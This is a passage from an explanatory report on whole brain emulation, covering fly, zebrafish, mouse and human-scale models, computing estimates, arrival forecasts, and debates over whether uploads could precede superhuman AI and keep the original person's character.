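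This is the strongest evidence so far that a wiring map can predict what a brain does, because the researchers fitted only one number. But the 91 percent refers to predictions about a few circuits, and the researchers didn't test most of a fly's behaviour. The model's neurons stay silent unless something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with feeding. Flies may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault points out that their wiring varies little between individuals and accounts for much of what their brains do, while in the mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning.

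Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons with the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion in film clips by adjusting its unknown values. Its neurons then responded much as the real ones do, a result that depended on having the correct wiring. The method works when researchers know what a circuit is for, but nobody could specify that for every circuit in a human brain.

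In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly brain to a simulated body. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article by Nexithon Technologies on an investment site, reports that Eon combined the 2024 model with a map of 139,255 neurons and a fly body simulation called NeuroMechFly. Sensory signals entered the network, activity spread through it, and the output moved the body. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. The article says Eon's researchers are candid about the model's limits, including that it has no plasticity and cannot form a memory.

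It is hard to judge how much the brain contributed to the walking. The map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, which carries commands to the legs, and Eon had no scan of the body. Eon's researchers had to infer which brain signals meant the fly intended to move, then connect those signals to the simulated body. Something other than the mapped neurons must therefore have turned the signals into movements of particular joints.

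The article also credits Eon's fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but this is probably the 2024 result relabeled. That result came from predictions about neurons in a model with no body, so it does not measure how well the simulated fly walked. Shiu works for Eon, owns shares in it, and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so neither of the main accounts of the 2024 model's success is fully independent of the company.

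Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The map removes one of these obstacles. Within days, enthusiasts were posting videos of the virtual fly playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at the code behind these later demonstrations, where he could find it, and concluded that most did not show a brain turning sensation into action. "We have not uploaded flies", he wrote. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the builders had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have produced most of the behaviour.

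His criticism suggests a simple way to check any such demonstration, including Eon's, by scrambling the wiring while keeping everything else the same. If the fly still walks or plays as well as before, the connectome was not responsible.

### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of a fish's brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well models can use such recordings to predict what the brain will do next. It contains about two hours of recordings from the fish that the Harvard, Janelia and Google team later imaged for its wiring map. The fish saw moving patterns, flashes and other images during nine tasks. Modellers train their models on part of the data from eight tasks, then test them on the rest of that data and on all the data from the ninth.

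One team trained a network directly on the video of the fish's brain. Given only a short stretch of past activity, it did better than models that use each neuron's activity, but the advantage largely disappeared when both had a longer stretch. On the task left out of training, it was better at predicting the next moment than moments further ahead. Training it on two other fish first did not help. The recordings capture only about one image a second, while some of the fish's neurons fire dozens of times in that interval, so even a perfect score would leave much of the brain's activity unexplained.

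A smaller zebrafish study gives more direct support to emulation. Researchers built a very simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons that help control eye movements in one fish, then compared it with recordings from 20 other fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. The wiring map of the ZAPBench fish should allow a similar test across a whole brain.

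Computer models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex and adjusted it to match the firing rates of real neurons. A later study found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex until researchers changed some of its connections. A model can therefore match one kind of recording well and still have the wrong wiring.

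### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. It used about 14,000 GPUs, the processors that also run most AI systems, and simulated around five minutes of brain activity. At its slowest, it ran at about 1/120 of real speed. At that rate, simulating the five minutes would have taken about ten hours.

The model's neuron count makes it sound closer to a human brain than it is. Its builders had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from MRI scans of one author's brain. Each point in those scans was a cube three millimetres wide, which contains nearly two million neurons on average. From this the builders could estimate how strongly two regions connect, but not which neurons connect to which. The model also had about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons puts at five to ten times too few.

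The builders adjusted the model until its activity resembled the person's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. They also used it to predict how people would rate the emotional content of images, with a correlation of about 0.66. The model can therefore reproduce some large-scale patterns. But each scan averages over so many neurons that many different wiring diagrams would produce much the same result, so the match is weak evidence that the model works as the person's brain does. The Fudan run is better evidence about computing, because it shows that present machines can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, though slowly.

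### How much computing a human emulation needs

Estimates for running a human brain at normal speed differ because they assume different models and different limits.

| What the computer models | What limits it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The simplest neurons | Moving data in and out of memory | About 20,000 GPUs |
| Five-compartment neurons, with every synapse updated 10,000 times a second | Arithmetic and memory speed | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second |
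| Five-compartment neurons, with each synapse updated only when a spike arrives | Memory capacity | 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips |

The first estimate is from Schons, who notes that the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data and would still run slowly. The second comes from multiplying the number of neurons and synapses by the cost of each:

Neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

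Synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Synapses account for 98 percent of the total operations, even when the neurons are modeled in some detail. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a similar total of about 10¹⁹ operations a second. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind that brain models need, so the arithmetic alone would take more than 200,000 of them. The real number is probably higher, because the chips would also have to read the data for every synapse 10,000 times a second.

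Most of those updates are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, and between spikes a synapse's state changes in a predictable way. A program can therefore wait until a spike arrives and then calculate all the changes since the last one, in about 100 operations. At one spike a second, this reduces the computation per synapse from 80,000 operations a second to about 100.

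The chips still have to store every synapse, including inactive ones. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 34,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Modeling plasticity would take more memory, because the chips would also have to store some of each synapse's recent history. Storing the numbers less precisely would reduce the total, as would leaving out the weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a brain model still behaves properly without those synapses. These choices produce the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

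### What would count as success

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* requires a "minimal brain emulation" to include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different cell types, use neuron models at least as detailed as single points, and run on the timescale of spikes. The same page defines a "whole brain" model as one with at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, which is stricter than the 90 percent in Zanichelli and colleagues' full paper.

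None of the models described above clearly meets this standard. BAAIWorm has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and the Fudan model has no accurate map. The Berkeley fly model comes closest, with about 91 percent of the fly's neurons, which meets the looser threshold but not the stricter one. It distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory cells but otherwise treats all neurons alike.

The list of requirements omits plasticity, although the full paper grades models on it. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal brain emulation and be unable to remember anything new. Schons, who co-wrote the paper, argues in his own essay that any viable emulation must also include changes in wiring due to activity, hormones, and some cells other than neurons. His list is more useful for an upload that is supposed to live and work as a person.

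A human emulation would be harder to test than a fly's, because researchers cannot record every neuron in a human brain and probably never will. During surgery, they have recorded about a hundred human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. An implant could record some of a candidate's neurons for months before her scan. Engineers could set aside some of those recordings when adjusting the model, then test whether the emulation predicts them. This would check only a tiny part of her brain.

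Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from animals. A team could teach a mouse a route through a maze, record some of its brain activity, scan its brain, and see whether the emulated mouse knew the route. Emulating other mice trained on different mazes would show whether the scans had captured what each mouse had learned or only how mice usually explore. The team could also give living and emulated mice the same drugs, or silence the same neurons in both, to test whether they respond alike for the same reasons.

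Memory would be a good test of the human emulation. Before the scan, the candidate could write down private events she had never told anyone about and seal the record. An emulation should recall many of them, while a model trained on her diary could only guess. The testers would also need to put the emulation in unfamiliar situations, since a model can do well in familiar ones by copying her past behaviour.

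Researchers would then have to teach the emulation something new and check that it remembered both the new material and the old after a day, a week and several months. Faults in the plasticity rules might take that long to appear. At the slowest speed of the Fudan run, the one-week test would take 840 days.

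## Whether a human emulation could come before superhuman AI

Some people hoped that the first mind to surpass human ability would be an upload, because they expected a copied person to be easier to trust than a newly designed machine. Under current forecasts, that is very unlikely unless AI development stops for a long time. Testing a human emulation would take months even if everything worked, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

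### The case for uploads first

In 2010, contributors to LessWrong debated whether donors worried about dangerous AI should fund work on emulation as a hedge. Supporters argued that an accurate upload would already care about whatever the original person cared about, while the designers of a new AI must work out what people care about and build it into the machine, and may get it wrong. One participant added that AI developers can save time by neglecting safety, since a machine with bad goals may still work well. On this view, an emulation that works at all has probably copied most of the person's motives along with their abilities.

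That last step may be wrong. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that goodness and ability are unlikely to be so tightly linked. Engineers might reproduce how a person's brain learns without reproducing what makes that person kind.

Supporters also pointed to people's long experience of judging one another. They preferred a world that uploads 1,000 engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people to one where scientists build an AI they believe to be friendly, examine it as best they can and connect it to the internet. If a few of the uploads proved dangerous, the others could stop them. The public would also understand the danger, since everyone has some idea of what a ruthless person might do with power.

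Critics replied that people often misuse power, and that evolution may have favoured brains that are good at gaining it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 LessWrong memo, adds that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model. The difference in visibility may be smaller than the memo suggests, because the operators of an emulation could read the state of every simulated neuron, though they would still have to work out what those states meant.

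Finally, supporters expected an upload to improve itself slowly, because brains are hard to rewrite, which would give other people more time to notice trouble and intervene. But the same difficulty makes safe improvement harder. One critic doubted that anyone could raise an upload's intelligence step by step without also changing what it wanted. Slow growth also protects people only while nothing faster exists, and a slow upload would fall behind if AI were already improving quickly.

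Staff at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two research groups concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, reportedly agreed in 2010 that it would probably be safer for emulations to come first. The participant who reported this warned that further analysis might overturn the judgement. He also doubted that speeding up emulation was the best use of money, partly because the neuroscience it required might produce powerful AI first.

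Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea in 2002 on grounds of timing. He was answering Eugen Leitl, who had sketched a plan in which a small group of uploads would put off enhancing themselves until they had scanned a few million people and spread the stored copies across the solar system. Yudkowsky asked how a world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people without somebody using spare machines to build an AI. Present hardware supports his objection. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

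### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast, which is conditional on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He thinks researchers could emulate a brain of that size, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, probably for about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, as late as the 2090s.

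He forecasts that the whole emulation will cost less than his estimate for a first human connectome at today's prices, so he presumably expects prices to fall over the next two decades.

Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. An upload of a particular person would therefore have to come after his date or depend on advances he does not forecast.

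An online explainer, *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, reports that Anders Sandberg's median date for the technology is 2064. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Forecasters may be predicting different achievements. The memo notes that expert estimates generally refer to simulating a human brain for a few seconds, while an upload doing a job would have to run for months. Researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT have no agreed standard for a "good enough" emulation, and one of them thinks the soundest approach is to start with a small worm.

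AI is much further along than brain emulation. By late 2026, AI agents could finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (Marblestone and Payne) describes leading systems as already rivalling humans at many economically important tasks. These systems do not yet surpass people at everything, but the memo puts general AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even the later date comes before Schons's optimistic date for a generic emulation.

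More money for emulation could narrow the gap. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and the memo puts annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. The memo accepts that emulation would arrive sooner if it received as much money as AI. A sudden billion dollars would help less, because such a small field would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories.

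AI might also speed up emulation. Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect it to drive much of the next progress in mapping brains and simulating their circuits. Schons doubts that improving a few steps will greatly improve a process with dozens, many of which involve handling tissue. If Jain and Lichtman are right, emulation will arrive sooner because AI has advanced, which does little to help an upload arrive before superhuman AI.

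### How long it would take after general AI

The memo covers how quickly an emulation could follow if general AI arrived tomorrow and took over all the work that software can do. It lists three physical steps, which mostly have to happen in order.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons need 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
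| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan the human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue has to be fixed, embedded in gel, swollen, stained and imaged |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the most optimistic total and more than a year as a more realistic one. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before it killed a person to scan her brain.

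The scan shows why more intelligence would not remove the delay. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre. The gel in each block takes about 12 hours to set, and a second round of gel and swelling takes about 12 more. Each round of antibody staining takes about four hours. More robots could treat more blocks at once, but each gel would take just as long to set.

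The memo may also understate the manufacturing problem. It estimates that a one-year scan would need 16,000 fast microscopes, which do not yet exist at the required resolution. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Factories could expand while other teams studied neurons and mice, but the expansion would have to start before anyone knew whether the microscope design recorded the right information.

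Researchers could shorten the work on neurons by simulating how the molecules in a synapse behave instead of growing cells. Simulating ten seconds of one set of reactions in a single synaptic spine now takes about 2,400 processor-hours, and a useful measurement would cover minutes or hours. An AI could find much better methods, but researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

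A delay of a year would matter less if governments had stopped AI development at roughly human level. The memo's author sees such a moratorium as the main situation in which uploads could help, and estimates what early spending on emulation would add. He assumes that $100 million spent before general AI arrives would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project. That helps only if the moratorium collapses during the time saved. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that the saving matters is roughly

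h × Δ × e^(−hT),

where Δ is the time saved and T is the length of the project. This is largest when h = 1/T, which gives 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent. The author uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure.

He then assumes a 10 percent chance that uploads are useful at all, a 10 percent chance that a moratorium is politically possible, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if uploads arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of about three in a million for $100 million. The result depends heavily on the two 10 percent chances, which nobody has measured. Raising both to 50 percent would make the benefit 25 times larger.

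### The argument that partial success is harmful

The author of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable. An uploaded person might improve her own mind and then stop others from building an AI that kills everyone. The author's objection is to the research needed to get there, which he expects to help AI developers long before it produces a person. The argument has five premises:

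1. Researchers will learn to emulate some aspects of the brain well before they can emulate all of them.
2. Those aspects will include some of what makes brains intelligent, since a useful emulation has to learn and form new ideas.
3. AI developers will copy whatever works and use machine learning to fill in the rest.
4. Complete emulation is so hard that most projects will stop somewhere short of it.
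5. Faster progress towards superhuman AI makes human extinction more likely.

On this view, solving anything from 5 to 95 percent of the problem does harm. A partial emulation could be dangerous even if it couldn't talk and didn't resemble a person. Even a model of one neuron could be dangerous if it stayed accurate for a long time and showed how neurons learn. Someone could also take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times and train it for other tasks. The result would have some of a brain's learning ability without being a mouse or a human.

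The author considers several ways to avoid this. A secret project could keep its discoveries from AI companies, but it would have to stay secret for many years while employing a large staff. Engineers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one. They could emulate only fast electrical signals and leave out lasting plasticity, but the author thinks the result would be little more useful than a present-day language model.

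One commenter objected that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience, so leaks would change little. The author replied that the plan to use uploads assumes they can do something that existing AI cannot. If so, the research must at some point put that ability into a computer, and AI developers will want it. This reply is strong if the upload is meant to outthink AI, but weaker if she is chosen for her character, because a trustworthy person could be useful without being more capable than the machines around her.

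There is some evidence that AI developers want what neuroscience can offer. The essay cites Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist describes collecting data to find the brain's "core algorithm". The essay does not strongly claim that AI has borrowed much from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not yet having much to offer.

The memo turns that weak record into a number. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

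0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

By this estimate, investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day (range 0.2 to 4 days). The memo describes the calculation, made with help from the AI model Claude, as rough. The 3 percent is already generous to neuroscience, since the memo identifies almost no contribution in the past five years. Convolutional networks, which process images, clearly drew on knowledge of the brain, but transformers, the design behind modern language models, did not.

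This estimate does not refute the essay, because it averages over all neuroscience, most of which has come nowhere near a working emulation. A $100 million programme would probably not produce one either, and a day's acceleration may be a fair estimate of its effect. But the essay's warning applies mainly to a much larger programme that works out how brains learn. Nobody has done that yet, so the historical average is weak evidence about its effect.

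The author also lists ways he could be wrong. Partial emulations may be harder for AI developers to use than he expects. An emulation without learning might be both easy and useful. Another group might already have discovered the brain's learning methods, in which case an emulation project would have little left to leak. Research that only maps connections, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended in 2023, may also be an exception. The author says he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

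### Why mapping connections might be safer

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, and that anyone who understood these could soon build superhuman AI. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits for innate drives such as hunger, and for the social instincts that he thinks human morality depends on. He wants researchers to understand the steering circuits first, because otherwise engineers might build a powerful learning machine without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

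Byrnes thinks a connectome helps more with the steering circuits than with the cortex. In the cortex, it mostly records what an animal has already learned, much as the numbers in a trained AI model record the results of training but not the method. Scientists have also published thousands of studies of the cortex, so a larger map would add little about how it learns. The steering circuits are all different, and researchers have to study them one at a time. A commenter on the essay who defended Byrnes's position estimated that laboratories characterise about ten of these neuron groups a year, out of a few thousand, so the work would take centuries at that rate.

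Marblestone and Payne use a similar argument to ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with different social behaviour. These include male and female mice, the prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), the territorial tree shrew, and the naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Comparing the maps might show which circuits produce cooperation and help AI developers design better reward signals, the feedback that shapes an AI's behaviour in training. Both have an interest in the plan, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio.

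These maps would cover the cortex as well as the steering circuits. The essay argues that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and that the steering circuits probably wouldn't help much with AI safety. The existing map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is some evidence for Byrnes's view, since AI developers already have access to a detailed sample. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a whole brain may reveal things that a small piece does not.

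Byrnes also hoped that, with enough effort and luck, a finished human connectome might let emulation arrive a year or two before other forms of AI. In 2023 he thought it was not crazy to hope for such a map in the 2030s. The commenter defending his position in 2026 suggested a basic map might come in about 2040, or in 2050 or later. A map that late could still inform safety research if AI advanced slowly, but it is unlikely to make emulation arrive first.

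### Disagreements about facts and about risk

The commenter who defended mapping agreed with the other side that a project aiming at complete human emulation would probably create dangerous AI capabilities on the way. The two sides still disagree, partly over factual questions: how much a map reveals about learning, whether AI developers could use a partial emulation, and how quickly laboratories can process tissue. Experiments could answer some of these questions, but one that proved partial emulations useful to AI developers would itself help create those dangerous capabilities.

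People also differ on how dangerous AI is, but this affects the choice less directly than it might seem. Suppose a project has a chance p of producing a working upload before superhuman AI. Success would remove a share b of the danger from AI, and failure would increase that danger by a share h. The project lowers the danger on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × h.

This comparison does not depend on the size of the danger. If p is 1 percent and success would halve the danger, the project does more good than harm only if failure would increase the danger by less than about half a percent. Two people who accept those figures should agree on whether the project helps, even if one thinks AI will probably kill everyone and the other thinks the chance is small. The size of the danger does affect how much they should spend and whether they should accept the separate risk of giving an upload great power.

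The value of delay is harder to agree on. The essay argues that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could hold back AI research for a long time, so very little of that time is worth giving up for a small gain in safety knowledge. The commenter considers a worldwide halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely, noting that no authority routinely checks basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheaper or plagues easier to create. He would therefore accept slightly faster AI progress for a better chance of making AI safe.

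## Whether the upload would have the original's character

Suppose a halt to AI development lasted long enough for a team to upload someone whom many people trusted. The team would have chosen her for her character, so the plan would fail if copying changed it. Discussions of uploading often mix the question of whether the upload would keep her character with two others: whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. These questions can have different answers. A man whose head injury makes him callous is still conscious, and the law still treats him as the same man, but his family can no longer rely on him as they did. An exact twin of a kind woman would be just as kind, though she would be a different person.

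Other people's safety depends mainly on whether the upload still cares a great deal about their good. If she does, they benefit even if philosophers conclude that the original died in the scan. Her being conscious and having the original's name would do little to reassure them if she had stopped caring.

The highest levels of success on Sandberg and Bostrom's list do not require the upload to keep caring about other people. The strictest version of their social test requires that people who knew the original cannot tell whether an answer came from her or from the emulation. Their test of personal identity is whether the original could rationally care about the emulation's future as her own.

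### Whether the upload would be conscious

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of, while biological theorists hold that it depends on the living tissue itself. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) sides with the functionalists and asks what would happen if engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts.

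Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as she would have anyway and keeps saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or remain. It could vanish suddenly only if replacing one tiny component took her from full consciousness to none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely believing that her colour vision was normal. He finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would most likely remain, and that a complete upload would therefore be conscious too.

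In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) describes the philosopher Ned Block's argument for the biological theory. People who glimpse three rows of four letters seem to see all twelve. They can name three or four letters from whichever row a tester then picks, but only three or four in total if the tester picks none. Block infers that they experienced letters they could not report, and therefore that consciousness cannot just be the availability of information for use. Mandelbaum thinks the biological theory is unproven but still a serious possibility. Anyone who holds it must accept that the person in Chalmers's example could lose all experience without ever showing it.

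Chalmers's argument is little help in deciding whether to trust an upload, because it assumes that every part is a perfect functional copy. A perfect copy would treat people as the original did, but the makers of a real upload would have to find out whether their copy was accurate enough to do the same.

Consciousness might still affect motivation. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something is partly a matter of feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and perhaps no beliefs. Such an upload would probably do nothing, and its operators would notice. An upload with slightly altered desires would be harder to detect and more dangerous.

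### Whether the upload would be the same person

Chalmers gives one argument for survival and one against. The argument against starts with a scan that leaves the original, Dave, unharmed. A computer then runs the upload, DigiDave, while BioDave goes home in the old body.

1. When the scan leaves the original alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
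3. Therefore, after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

Some philosophers reject the second premise because they think a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. On this view, DigiDave would be Dave only if BioDave were gone, so Dave's survival would depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply based on Derek Parfit's work, in which Dave splits in two and survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, although he is not strictly identical to either.

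The argument for survival has engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with perfect functional copies. If Daveₙ is the person after n months, then

Dave₀ = Dave₁, Dave₁ = Dave₂, …, Dave₉₉ = Dave₁₀₀, so Dave₀ = Dave₁₀₀.

Anyone who denies one of these steps must hold that replacing 1 percent of a brain can end a person. Engineers could make the steps smaller, until the objector had to say the same of replacing a single neuron. And if Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that took an hour, a second or no time at all.

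Chalmers thinks that people who deny a copy is the original person can best defend their view by arguing that the intermediate stages of replacement matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. This argument counts against any upload made by the methods now in prospect, because they destroy the brain before the model starts and never produce a partly replaced brain. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive a destructive scan too, but he would hesitate before having one.

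Other philosophers are also divided over whether a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death.

### Consent and promises

A candidate for uploading needs to know about this disagreement before she consents. If a copy would not be her, the team is asking her to die so that someone very like her can do a job. She might agree, as people sometimes give their lives for others, but the team could not honestly promise that she would wake up.

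The question of identity also affects promises. Suppose she promises before the scan to give up her powers after five years. The upload remembers the promise but might decide that somebody else made it. Chalmers observes that if the original were still alive, people would naturally deny the upload a claim to the original's possessions and friends. An upload denied these could fairly ask why it should inherit the original's obligations. If a person can survive as several copies, each copy would seem to inherit every promise, including those that only one of them could keep.

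The team could ask the upload to repeat the promise once she was running. That would settle who had made it, but not whether she would keep it. If she had the original's character, she would still care about the people the promise protects, and so would have a reason to keep it whatever she believed about identity, whereas an upload whose character had changed might use doubt about whether she was the person who first made the promise as an excuse to break it.

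### How a copying error could change character

If the model's neurons were badly wrong, the upload would probably be incoherent, and the makers would know at once. A small fault in the plasticity rules could be much harder to notice. The upload might wake with the right memories, turns of phrase and sense of humour, yet change a little wrongly after each experience. She might take slightly less pleasure in company, or learn more from an insult than from a favour. She could end up recognisable but learning and feeling differently, as a person might after years on a drug.

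Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fault removes 0.1 percent of her remaining readiness to help each day. After d days she has 0.999ᵈ of it left:

- after a week, 99.3 percent
- after one year, 69 percent
- after five years, 16 percent

At five times human speed, the whole decline would take one calendar year. A real fault might level off, do no harm or even make her kinder. But a fault of this size would be almost invisible in the first week.

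Leaving out the brain chemistry that a wiring map does not show could also cause an error. Mandelbaum points out that chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can switch whole circuits on or off, and that drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring. A model built from the wiring alone might therefore have an energetic woman's memories without her energy.

Mandelbaum's objection is a strong one against copying only the wiring, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation to need more than that. The consensus in an informal poll at their 2007 workshop was that it would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Some participants thought that reproducing an individual would require at least the ion channels and other electrical properties of each neuron. The objection therefore shows that a faithful upload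 would be harder to make, but not that it is impossible.

### Evidence from drugs, lost sleep and brain injury

Some of the clearest evidence that chemistry can change what people want comes from Parkinson's disease, which doctors often treat with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine in the brain. Some patients develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) found that about 46 percent of patients in a group with high use of these drugs developed such a disorder within five years. The risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually faded after patients stopped the drug.

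Other studies give lower figures, partly because they count cases differently. *Impulse control disorders and use of dopamine agonists* (Turcano, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) examined the medical records of 831 people whose disease began by the age of 50. It found impulse control disorders in 14.5 percent of those who had taken a dopamine agonist, though records can miss behaviour that patients hide. Doctors lowered the dose for 40 of the 60 affected patients, and all 40 improved. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020), a study in Luxembourg, found such disorders in 15.4 percent of patients on the drugs and 6.9 percent of the rest. The share among those on the drugs rose over two years.

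These patients kept their memories and their families still knew them, yet some came to want things they had not wanted before, often after months or years. An upload's makers should fear a similar change. The comparison is imperfect because Parkinson's disease had already damaged these patients' dopamine systems, and because a compulsion to gamble is different from indifference to other people. Most patients who take the drugs never develop a disorder, so a similar fault might change one upload and leave another almost untouched.

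Sleep research has measured helpfulness more directly. In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people how willing they were to help others, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. After the sleepless night, 78 percent were less willing, and the drop was similar for strangers and people they knew. Changes in mood did not explain the drop, and it was not clearly smaller in people with more empathy. The researchers also examined more than three million American charitable donations and found that the amounts given fell by about 10 percent in the week when the clocks went forward, but not in Arizona or Hawaii, which do not change their clocks.

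The average fall in the laboratory was small, from 3.88 to 3.59 on the questionnaire's scale, and the donation records do not include how long anyone slept. Even so, the results suggest that a modest change in the state of the brain can make someone less generous while leaving her recognisably herself. An upload might stay less generous if its model of sleep were wrong. *Human Prosocial Preferences Are Related to Slow-Wave Activity in Sleep* reports that people with deeper sleep in a brain region used for understanding others acted more generously in an economic task. This is only a correlation, but it gives engineers a reason not to treat sleep as optional.

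Brain injury can do more lasting damage. Ben Simon and colleagues cite cases of "acquired sociopathy", in which damage to regions used for social thinking made people less empathetic and less inclined to help. A person can therefore lose kindness while much of the mind still works. But these injuries destroy tissue, and an upload with an equally large fault would probably alarm her friends quickly. The Parkinson's cases are a better guide to faults that friends might miss.

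### Filling gaps with machine learning

Engineers will probably lack data on some of the processes they need to emulate. They could fill a gap with a simulation inside the emulation, a flexible program trained until the whole model's output matches recordings of real brains or behaviour.

The danger is greatest if the trained part controls learning. Recordings from human neurons usually last minutes, and many different learning rules could fit a few minutes of activity equally well. At first, the upload would act like the original because her habits and memories are in the scanned wiring. As the upload gained experience, the trained part would change that wiring in its own way, and more and more of the upload's mind would come from a learning process that was not the original's.

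Training may also preserve ability better than kindness. Engineers would notice and fix an upload's inability to do arithmetic, but an upload that had become a little less troubled by other people's pain might still pass every test of competence. Training the upload to imitate the original's kind behaviour would help only in situations like those in the training data.

Some gaps can be filled safely. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach depends on finding a level of detail below which a simpler model can replace the real process without affecting anything larger. A trained model of how the eye responds to light might meet that condition, but one that determines how months of experience change a person would need much stronger evidence, such as animal tests lasting as long as the upload is supposed to work.

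### A week of interviews

Suppose a team uploads a woman known for her kindness. Twelve relatives and friends talk to the upload for a week. She remembers family quarrels, asks after a sick neighbour and comforts her brother when he cries. All twelve say that it is her. But the scan destroyed her brain, so they can only compare the upload with their memories of her, and grief may make them want to believe that she survived.

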